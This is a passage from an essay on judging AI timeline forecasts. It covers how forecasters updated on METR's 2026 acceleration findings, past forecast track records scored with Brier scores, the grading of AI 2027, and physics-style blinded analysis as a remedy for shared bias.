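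Some readers checked what they could. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's published capability scores and found that a one-time jump with Claude Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, fitted them quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's central estimate.

Tadepalli thought the reaction was too fast and called people's changes of mind "suspiciously asymmetric", noting that some had written of feeling physically ill at METR's findings. Asymmetry can be measured because, under probability theory, a forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have after seeing the evidence. Suppose someone gives an SAR in 2027 a 30% chance and thinks it 40% likely that METR will report a large acceleration. If such a report would raise their probability to 50%, a report of no large acceleration has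 to lower it to about 17%. If they would have stayed at 30% after a report of no large acceleration, moving to 50% after the opposite report breaks this rule.

Reassuring evidence did appear that month. Grendel1209 (2026) argued in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's own report on research acceleration should count against METR's conclusions. OpenAI's models were not far behind Anthropic's, so its research should have sped up by a similar amount. Its researchers were using far more AI than in July, but the number of experiments each ran had nearly leveled off. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave lengths 33 times greater than those estimated from OpenAI's data and 41 times greater than those from Google's.

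A forecaster who moved their date earlier because of METR's report should have moved it at least somewhat later because of the evidence in OpenAI's report. That evidence doesn't flatly contradict METR's estimate, which concerned how fast models improve on well-specified tasks, not how well they handle messy ones. It's also unclear how many people ignored the evidence, since the AI Futures Project and Davidson had already published by the time forum users were discussing OpenAI's report, around 19 November. To show that a particular forecaster responded unevenly to the two reports, one would need that person's probabilities before and after each.

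In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mowshowitz complained instead that many people seemed to be making an update they should have made months before, since METR's findings matched what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The same rule about averages supports part of this. Someone who was 90% sure that METR would report a large acceleration, and gave an SAR in 2027 a 30% chance, could have moved to at most 33% after the report. Anyone who moved much further must have been either surprised by the report or reacting to other people's reactions.

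Being surprised was defensible, however, because company statements are weaker evidence than an outside investigation, even one that uses the company's data. Some people had also changed their forecasts earlier in the year. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, after seeing how well AI handled very large programming tasks.

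Forecasters who see the same good evidence should change their forecasts in the same direction. The details of those changes give some clue whether they were reasoning or copying. Davidson, for example, changed the forecast for early automation more than the one for an intelligence explosion, and gave separate reasons for each. The forecasters' estimates also still differed. For TED-AI by the end of 2027, Valentine gave about 20% and cited 30% from Christiano, while members of the AI Futures Project gave 35–65%. Pure imitation would probably have produced closer estimates. But they all became more confident because of one METR investigation of one company, so a mistake in that investigation would affect all their forecasts.

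### Motives on both sides

Some forecasters benefit from predicting that powerful AI is near, which may tempt readers to discount their forecasts. For AI companies, such predictions can attract investors and staff. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as the only AI company with an official date. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. More recently, as Cotra notes, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. AI safety groups also get more money and attention if the danger seems close. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post added that AI safety researchers are among the most important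 people in history if they are right, a belief that flatters them.

Some people and institutions benefit from late forecasts too. An early date would embarrass a critic who has said for years that progress is about to stall. A late date suits universities and professional bodies, which have invested in training that takes a decade to yield benefits, and it lets governments put off unpopular decisions. Even an AI company may prefer a later date if crossing a threshold in its own safety policy would bring new obligations.

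People can find a motive for almost any forecast, so motives do little to separate good forecasts from bad ones, but they do affect how strong a statement is as evidence. Suppose a company would predict early AI 90% of the time if it were really coming early and 80% of the time if it weren't. A listener who thought early AI was 50% likely should then move only to 53% on hearing the prediction. The company's incentive makes its prediction nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make early AI less likely. A listener who drops to 30% because the company wants people to believe in early AI is mistakenly treating the motive as evidence about the technology.

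Motives can also explain the forecasts of only some of the people who expect AI soon. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) is skeptical of imminent superintelligence but points out that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously, not just company employees. Todd recalls that many readers accused him of repeating AI executives' hype in his March 2025 article on AGI by 2030. In October 2026, he concluded that he had underestimated the pace of progress.

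### Distance and knowledge

Outsiders' independence from insiders, who influence one another heavily, is useful only if the outsiders also know something about the subject. Suppose a group of insiders has a shared error with a standard deviation of four years, and an outsider has an independent error with a standard deviation of eight. Weighting the group and the outsider equally gives an error of about 4.5 years, compared with four for the insiders alone. The best weights, 80% for the insiders and 20% for the outsider, reduce the error only to about 3.6 years.

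Even that small gain requires the outsider's errors to be independent. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent AI progress even more than AI experts did, so averaging their forecasts with the experts' would have made the result less accurate.

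## How past forecasts compare with what happened

Adding independent opinions helps only if the forecasters are reasonably accurate. The most direct evidence of their accuracy is their track record, and many AI forecasts from 2021 to 2025 can now be checked. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, and groups that seemed to confirm one another were often wrong in the same direction.

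### How to score a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the probability $p$ that a forecaster gave and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2.$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and anyone can score 0.25 by always answering 50%.

A survey of 421 people provides a small example. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three ratings, as Epoch AI reports. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, so the Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. (A fourth question, about persuasion,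 has no answer because OpenAI dropped that category.)

The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone believes an event has probability $q$ but reports $p$, the score they should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The first term disappears only if they report what they believe, and the second doesn't depend on the report.

Calibration is a narrower test, which a forecaster passes if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Measuring it takes many forecasts. Todd made five formal forecasts about AI in 2025, and three results fell within his stated ranges. If those were 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still get three or fewer results within range about a quarter of the time.

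None of this works for a date that is still ahead, and waiting helps little. Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of next year and another gives it 2%. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence favors the second forecaster by a factor of only 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. People therefore check distant dates indirectly, by looking at nearer predictions from the same method, but forecasters often don't supply any. In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for publicly predicting powerful AI by early 2027, but wished the company had also predicted what would happen before then.

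### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of those 38 were about what AI could do. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result, using figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

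| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no question gives a Brier score of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to each one. This comparison is a little unfair to them, because answering 50% to everything would have done badly on the tournament's many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen.

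These four results favor the experts over the superforecasters, but how strongly depends on whether the results were independent. If they were, the chance of all four happening was about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 500 by the experts', which favors the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four may have depended mainly on whether language models were about to improve quickly. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four was just the chance of the least likely one, and they favor the experts by only 3.7 to 1. The true figure is probably closer to 3.7 to 1, since the same few models tend to do well on all such tests.

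These forecasters underestimated AI because of something particular to AI, not because they were pessimistic about technology in general. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

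Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slowly changing quantities.

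The Forecasting Research Institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. More evidence will come in 2030, when the next large set of questions can be scored. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

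### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The AI Digest survey drew a very different group. Most respondents found it through posts on X and a newsletter. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. They answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model during that time. The second column includes o3's scores where available.

| Measure, for the end of 2025 | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
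|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
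| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents did well on the benchmarks but expected only about half of the companies' actual revenue. Some of the shortfall arose because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, from August 2024. Many also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Cotra, who came third of the 421 respondents, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her own forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

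LEAP's panelists did worse on one of the same tests, although they answered later. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. The AI Digest respondents had forecast 40% by the end of 2025 more than six months before Todd joined, so who was forecasting mattered more here than how much news they had seen.

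LEAP's forecasts were too low on several other questions. Most panelists expected AI's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. The superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Todd expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, by the end of 2026. That was well above the panel's average forecast, but AI scored 53% a year early. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030.

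Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, the same rate of progress takes it from 10% to 20%, but he had pictured it going from 10% to 12%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel's experts and superforecasters also raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026. Scores from 2025 therefore reflect opinions that many panelists no longer hold.

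The largest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts repeated its survey of AI researchers in December 2024, with more than a thousand responding, and the results appeared in 2026. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions, each with a million-dollar reward. AI appears to have solved one of them, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

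A median thirty years away still allows for an early arrival. If the researchers had thought a solution equally likely in every year, their median would imply a 4% chance by September 2026. Other forecasters also thought an early solution unlikely. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 10% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. The panel's superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers. Todd's own estimate was 7% by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

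AI Impacts asks almost identical questions in its survey every year, according to its *FAQ*, so the next round should show how far researchers have moved this date and whether they have also moved their dates for things AI has not done yet.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. This doesn't help much in choosing between dates, because people who expected transformative AI in 2030 and people who expected it in 2060 made mostly similar predictions for the 2026 economy.

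Leaders of AI companies were the main group whose forecasts were too early. Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that it would have been reasonable to expect anything they promised in six months to take six to eighteen. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, grades more strictly and counts only one of five settled predictions as correct, the gold medal at the Olympiad. The predictions it marks wrong include Dario Amodei's about AI writing 90% of code and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

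The two verdicts differ partly because the website marks a prediction wrong if it misses its deadline, whether by a month or a decade, while Todd measures the delay. The delay is more useful for judging timelines. The website also lists the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average. But even Todd's rule allows a wide range of dates over longer periods. If the delay grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, the powerful AI that Anthropic predicted in March 2025 for late 2026 or early 2027 could arrive at any time from then to about the end of 2030.

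### How AI 2027's forecasters graded it

A scenario with dates contains many small predictions, so people can grade it long before its ending is due. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this for *AI 2027* by estimating a "pace of progress" multiplier for each quantity. The multiplier is, in effect, how far events have advanced along the scenario's timeline divided by the time that has passed. In the scenario, leading companies were worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six and a half months. That is a pace of just under 40%, close to the 44% that Lifland has quoted as the group's estimate for valuations.

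The overall figure in February 2026, 65% of the story's speed, came from averaging over categories of prediction, which gave 58–66% depending on the kind of average. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than direct measures of what AI can do. That reason is sensible, but the choice of average can move the forecast by about 11 months. In the story, AI begins to take over AI research about 21 months after publication. This would happen around April 2028 at 58% of the story's speed, and around May 2027 at 84%.

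For some quantities it was unclear what the forecast had been. For example, METR's time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run among those from the group's April 2025 model that matched the story's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the group had published by mistake.

Uplift had a pace of only 17%, mostly because Kokotajlo and Lifland had lowered their estimate of the starting point, as they explained in comments on Second Thoughts. For example, if the story had uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4, and the AI Futures Project later decided it had risen from 1.05 to 1.25, uplift would have grown by the predicted amount but gone only a quarter of the way from 1.2 to 1.4. The AI Futures Project says it set the original figure too high because METR had not yet published its study finding that AI tools slowed programmers down. Lifland also pointed out that the 80%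 Second Thoughts had given for revenue was an average of revenue and valuation, and that revenue alone was ahead of the story.

By July 2026 the group had raised its estimate to about 75%, and in August it gave a range of 70–90%. Part of the rise came from new data showing that revenue was still growing faster than in the story, but the group had also changed its list of predictions. It removed those about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025 because they were old. The story had scores on one of those benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, rising from 72% to 85%, but the best model reached only 74.5%. Removing that prediction probably raised the average, while removing the computing predictions, which were mostly on schedule, may have lowered it. The group also began to grade uplift inside companies separately from uplift for the public. Because of these changes, readers can't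 attribute the whole rise from 65% to faster progress.

The group's largest error was in predicting how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. The forecasters later wondered whether to drop that category too, because public awareness doesn't change how fast AI improves. That is a fair reason, but dropping it would also have given an earlier date. Each of these decisions is reasonable alone. The problem is that the forecasters made them about their own forecast after seeing the results, though they were open about it and, on uplift, rather hard on themselves.

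Grading the written predictions takes even more judgment. Lifland and Kokotajlo rated most of them as on schedule, but admitted that one passage, about how companies train AI to follow rules, was already true when they published it. The predictions were more clearly wrong about the race between companies. In the story the leader is three to nine months ahead, but by early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real lead was two months at most.

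Outsiders have checked parts of two forecasts that predicted AGI by 2027. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written by a reader six months after the story's publication, found that AI had passed the score for using a computer that the story forecast for August 2025, but only on 3 October. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades *Situational Awareness*, an essay from 2024. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that freely available models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade. The scorecard also lists in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to move the standard later.

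### Shared errors and lucky winners

Before 2025, superforecasters, domain experts, AI researchers and the public all expected slow progress in AI. These groups had different training and incentives, yet nearly all of them underestimated how fast AI would progress. Their agreement reflected a shared expectation. Cotra's Biological Anchors report shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Alexander noted that its minor errors mostly went in the same direction as its large error about algorithms.

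Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 succeeded or failed largely because AI improved faster after 2024 than before. That is close to a single observation, however many benchmarks recorded it, so it does not show that whoever expects the fastest progress is the best forecaster. Anyone who always predicts fast progress will do well in a fast period. If progress had returned to its earlier pace, the superforecasters would now have the best record and the AI Digest respondents would look naive.

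People also tend to notice good forecasts only after they have succeeded. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about how AI would develop over the following years. Many readers have found it impressively accurate, and Kokotajlo and colleagues list "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed *AI 2027*. The story was wrong about some things, and Kokotajlo has acknowledged, for example, that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

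The 2021 story is stronger evidence of his skill if fewer other people were writing such stories. In an invented example, 100 people write them. Five are skilled and each have a 60% chance of producing an impressive story, while the other 95 each have a 5% chance of doing so by luck. On average, three skilled writers and nearly five lucky ones succeed, so a writer whom readers notice for a success has only a 39% chance of being skilled. A second success would raise that to 88%. It would be much stronger evidence than the first because readers would have picked out the writer beforehand.

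*AI 2027* is such a second test for Kokotajlo, and so far it has gone fairly well. Todd calls it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. But the 88% is too high, because the calculation treats a lucky writer's second success as independent of the first. Both of Kokotajlo's stories describe rapid progress, so one long run of rapid progress would make both look accurate. The second success is still some evidence of skill.

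A good record of forecasting steady AI progress may not show that a forecaster can predict a sudden acceleration. A commenter on Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* combines two stories, one in which AI improves fairly steadily until early 2027 and another in which it then suddenly takes over most office work. The first can come true without the second. The blog's author similarly wrote that people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who expect something messier don't differ much in their predictions until AI is already very strong. Lifland replied that there would be evidence before then, though it would take care to interpret. In February, he and Kokotajlo had guessed that it would be hard to be confident by the end of 2026 about whether the explosion would begin in 2027.

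The available data support this worry. Forecasters' accuracy was unrelated to their long-range views in the 2022 tournament. It was almost unrelated in the AI Digest survey, although people who gave earlier dates also forecast higher benchmark scores. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that forecasters can disagree about what benchmark scores mean, which no benchmark result can settle. Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, disagrees with Lifland more about this than about how fast the scores will rise.

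Near-term checks are better at exposing a faulty part of a model. METR's November report did this for the model that Lifland and colleagues had used in August. That check was informative because the model's date depends directly on how much AI speeds up AI research. A correct prediction about revenue or public opinion would have tested much less of the model.

### Testing a model on the past

Forecasters can test a model without waiting for the outcome by running a hindcast, which gives the model only the data available at some past date and compares its output with what followed. The main problem is leakage, where information from after that date gets into the test. AI forecasting systems are an obvious example, because their training data may include the outcome. ForecastBench, a test of such systems, avoids leakage by using only questions about events that have not happened yet, as Epoch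 AI explains. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that good results on past questions have not reliably carried over to live tests.

Models of AI timelines contain another kind of leak, because their builders choose the equations, the inputs and the data to include already knowing what happened. Those choices still reflect that knowledge even if the recent data is removed from the model.

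Lifland and Kokotajlo reported one partial hindcast of their newer timelines model. They estimated that if they had used it in April 2025, the time horizon's actual pace by early 2026 would have been 0.66 to 1.04 times the prediction, making the forecast about right or somewhat too fast. But they released the model in December 2025, when most of the results were already known, and they tested only a path set up to match the dates in *AI 2027*, not the model's whole range of forecasts.

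A simpler hindcast uses the curves behind the April 2025 model, which started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025. The table extends several of these curves by 13 months, to April 2026, when AI had reached a time horizon of three hours. It also shows how long each curve takes to reach the ten-year horizon that Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need. These figures leave out the extra speedup from AI research.

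| Curve | Horizon in April 2026 | Wait for a ten-year horizon, from March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 54 minutes | 114 months |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 1.9 hours | 73 months |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 2.4 hours | 37 months |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 3.3 hours | 57 months |
| First doubling 3.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 5.3 hours | 29 months |

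The three-hour measurement is strong evidence against the 7-month trend, METR's estimate for 2019–2025, and fits the 3.5-month trend best. This is useful because the faster trend rested on only a few data points in April 2025. However, METR has since revised its set of tasks, so the first and last measurements are not exactly comparable.

The hindcast is much less useful for choosing the shape of the curve. The forecasts in the third and fourth rows are both within about 40 minutes of the measured horizon, yet their waits differ by 20 months, and the curve that fits slightly worse gives the earlier date. If the first doubling took about 4.2 months and each later one was 10% shorter than the last, the curve would also give a three-hour horizon in April 2026, but it would reach a ten-year horizon after 34 months instead of 57. Thirteen months of data are not enough to distinguish these curves,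 because they diverge mainly after the period measured so far.

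## Replication and blinded analysis

People who test a model on the past already know what happened, but they can avoid seeing their own forecast until they have finished the model. Many physicists now hide their results from themselves until the analysis is finished, partly because measurements in physics have sometimes agreed closely and all been wrong.

### Measurements that were wrong together

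Isaac (2022) describes in *Escape from Zanzibar* how physicists measured the speed of light in the 1930s and 1940s.

| Year | Source | Method | Speed of light (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | Rotating mirror | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | Electrically modulated light | 299,771 ± 15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | Electrically modulated light | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | Electrically modulated light | 299,776 ± 14 |
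| 1942 | Birge | Recommended value from all the data | 299,776 ± 4 |
| 1947 | Essen | Radio waves in a metal cylinder | 299,793 ± 9 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | Radar | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | Modulated light over several kilometers | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

The modern value for the speed of light is 299,792.458 km/s, which is above the figure Raymond Birge recommended by about four times his stated error. Looking back in 1957, Birge noted that six investigators had obtained eight results by four completely different methods, and that the results had agreed about twice as well as their stated errors predicted. Each method could go wrong in its own way, so nobody would have expected them all to be wrong in the same direction by about the same amount. Birge suggested that an experimenter whose first results are far from the accepted value looks for faults in the equipment until the result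 comes close to it, and then stops.

Part of the surprise came from an error estimate that was too small. Birge calculated the ±6 for the 1935 measurement after excluding the most scattered observations as bad. If he had kept them all, the error would have been about ±13, and the modern value would be less than 1.5 times that error away.

People who needed the speed of light for other work corrected the accepted value. British engineers guiding bombers by radar during the war found that their distances were accurate only if they assumed a higher speed. Carl Aslakson, who was surveying land by radar, found a similar discrepancy, checked the equipment, and as a last resort calculated the speed from distances that ground surveys had already measured.

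Henrion and Fischhoff, in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), checked whether this was typical by counting how often a new measurement fell more than 2.3 stated errors from the old one. If the stated errors were accurate and the actual errors followed a bell curve, this would happen 2% of the time. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) report in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* that it happened about 10–40% of the time. In one case, the results were too close together instead. Experimenters comparing two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, knew that the ratio should be 1. Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, reports that their results clustered so tightly around 1 that chance would produce such agreement only once in 200 times.

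Forecasts have a worse record than measurements. In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, Shlyakhter (1994) compared United Nations population projections and US energy projections with what happened. If the published high and low figures are read as one standard deviation from the central projection, the curves fitted to these records imply that nearly half of outcomes fall more than two standard deviations away. The share is about a quarter for physical measurements and 5% for a bell curve. Energy forecasts for 1990 made in 1987 were somewhat more accurate than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so outcomes fell outside them about as often.

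The physicist Richard Feynman told a famous story of this kind about the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan measured it with falling oil drops and got a value slightly too low. In Feynman's telling, each later measurement was a little higher than the last, because physicists looked hard for mistakes only when their result was too far above Millikan's. The values in SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) don't show this slow climb. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan got 1.592 in 1913 and again in 1917. X-ray measurements gave 1.592 in 1928, 1.599 in 1929 and 1.603 in 1931. The modern value is 1.602. The measured value jumped within about three years, once physicists had a second method that worked well. The 1928 result is the only one that clearly looks as if Millikan's value had influenced it.

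Feynman's story is therefore a better example of a shared input than of timid experimenters. Every oil-drop experiment requires a figure for the viscosity of air, and the one Millikan used was wrong. Repeating the experiment with more drops would not have revealed the mistake, whereas the X-ray method didn't use that figure.

*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) analyzes 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Physics results agreed better when they were published around the same time, which suggests that expectations or shared methods influenced them. Disagreement was most common when laboratories measured the same sample without knowing what value to expect or what the others had found. Results from two such laboratories differed by more than five times their combined stated error 12% of the time, compared with 2.4% in particle physics. Something other than blinding must explain part of that gap,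 because the most experienced national laboratories agreed well when they measured physical standards such as mass and length under the same blind conditions.

### How checking for mistakes creates agreement

People check surprising results more carefully than expected ones. This is usually sensible, but it means that the mistakes that survive are mostly those that bring a result closer to what people expected. Jeng gives the example of Nichols and Hull, who first measured the pressure of light and matched theory to within 1%. Later readers found that they had used a wrong constant, mixed up two kinds of logarithm and made several errors in units. Correcting these mistakes widened the gap to 10%. Nichols and Hull would probably have found the mistakes themselves if their first answer had been 10% off.

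The same thing can happen with computer models. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* points out that people look for bugs when the output surprises them, so they tend to find the bugs that cause surprising results and miss the others.

Two people who expect the same wrong date can both reach it this way without communicating. Suppose both expect 2032, a sound model would give 2040, and each draft of a model has a random error with a standard deviation of five years. If both keep their first drafts, the chance that both get a date within two years of 2032 is less than 1%. If each instead keeps revising, with a new random error each time, and stops at the first date in that range, each has a 62% chance of getting there within ten drafts, and the chance that both do is 38%.

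Small choices can have a similar effect. *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) describes an experimenter who filters data with ten rules. If each rule lets through just 1% too many of the events that look like a discovery, the experimenter can get a false discovery three standard deviations above the background. In a forecast whose waiting time is proportional to each of ten inputs, choosing every input 5% too high would turn a five-year wait into one of about eight years, even though nobody would object to any of the ten choices.

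Klein and Roodman compared 83 measurements of four particle properties with the averages published before each one and with the values accepted in 2004. The measurements were closer to the earlier averages than to the 2004 values. Klein and Roodman are careful about how much this proves, because they picked the four properties themselves and techniques with a common flaw would leave the same pattern. They argue that blinding is needed because nobody can estimate afterward how much earlier results biased a measurement, so the only remedy is to prevent the bias.

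### How blinding works

In a blinded analysis, researchers hide the result, or something needed to calculate it, until they have made every choice that could affect it. For a single number, such as a date, the simplest method is a hidden offset:

1. A program picks a random number that nobody sees and adds it to the result. It may also flip the sign, so that an increase looks like a decrease.
2. The researchers select data, fix bugs and estimate errors while seeing only the disguised result.
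3. They agree that the work is finished, and on what they will do if the answer looks absurd.
4. They remove the disguise and publish the result. If they change anything afterward, they say so.

The KTeV experiment first used this method to measure a small difference between matter and antimatter in the decay of particles called kaons. Two earlier experiments had disagreed, and theorists' predictions varied widely. The random offset came from a range several times wider than those predictions, so the team could not infer the real result from the disguised one. They removed the offset only a week before announcing the result.

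Another group's experience shows how much blinding can change a result. William Fairbank's group had measured charges of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 on small metal spheres, in units of the electron's charge. These are close to −1/3, 0 and +1/3, the values expected if some of the spheres carried a single quark. Others could not find free quarks, so the group added a random offset to its raw data and repeated the calculations. Jeng reports that the new results were +0.189 and +0.253, which fit no major theory.

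An AI forecaster could do the same with a few lines of code. If the hidden number were eleven years, a model that gave 2033 would display 2044. Fixing a nine-month error would still move the displayed date by nine months, so the forecaster could measure the effect of the fix without knowing whether it had brought the date closer to the one they expected.

A graph can reveal the result that a blinded analysis is meant to hide. In BABAR, another particle experiment, an ordinary plot of the data would have shown the result, so the team plotted the differences between the data and the fitted curve instead. Someone fitting a curve to AI time horizons could likewise check how well it matches past measurements without seeing its projection into the future.

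A hidden offset is useless if people can do the calculation in their heads, as they nearly can with the AI Futures Project's simple uplift formula. Splitting up the inputs would work better, as in an experiment on the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron. One group measured a frequency and another measured the magnetic field, and neither could calculate the answer without the other's number. Similarly, three people could each estimate one of the uplift formula's three inputs and combine them only at the end. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters instead tried not to look at the result, which is a weaker safeguard because each of them knew all three inputs.

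In 2015 the law professor Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter proposed in *Nature* that biologists and social scientists adopt blinding too. Their version hides data values, labels or both, according to Inside Higher Ed. MacCoun said that too many published results were statistically significant given their sample sizes, and PsyPost quotes him attributing much of this to confirmation bias. Hiding labels would suit forecasting well. A forecaster could fit growth curves to rescaled datasets called A, B and C without knowing which was revenue and which was METR's time horizon.

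Blinding removes only one kind of error. A blinded analysis will still give the wrong answer if the data are wrong or the method is flawed.

### One dataset and many teams

Researchers with no preferred answer can still disagree because they make different reasonable choices. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of soccer matches and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency and nine did not. The estimated odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for lighter-skinned players. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of this range.

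Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams processed the data the same way. For each hypothesis, about a fifth of the teams on average disagreed with the majority. The teams' intermediate maps of brain activity were often similar even when their conclusions differed, so much of the disagreement came from the last steps, when teams decided what counted as a positive result.

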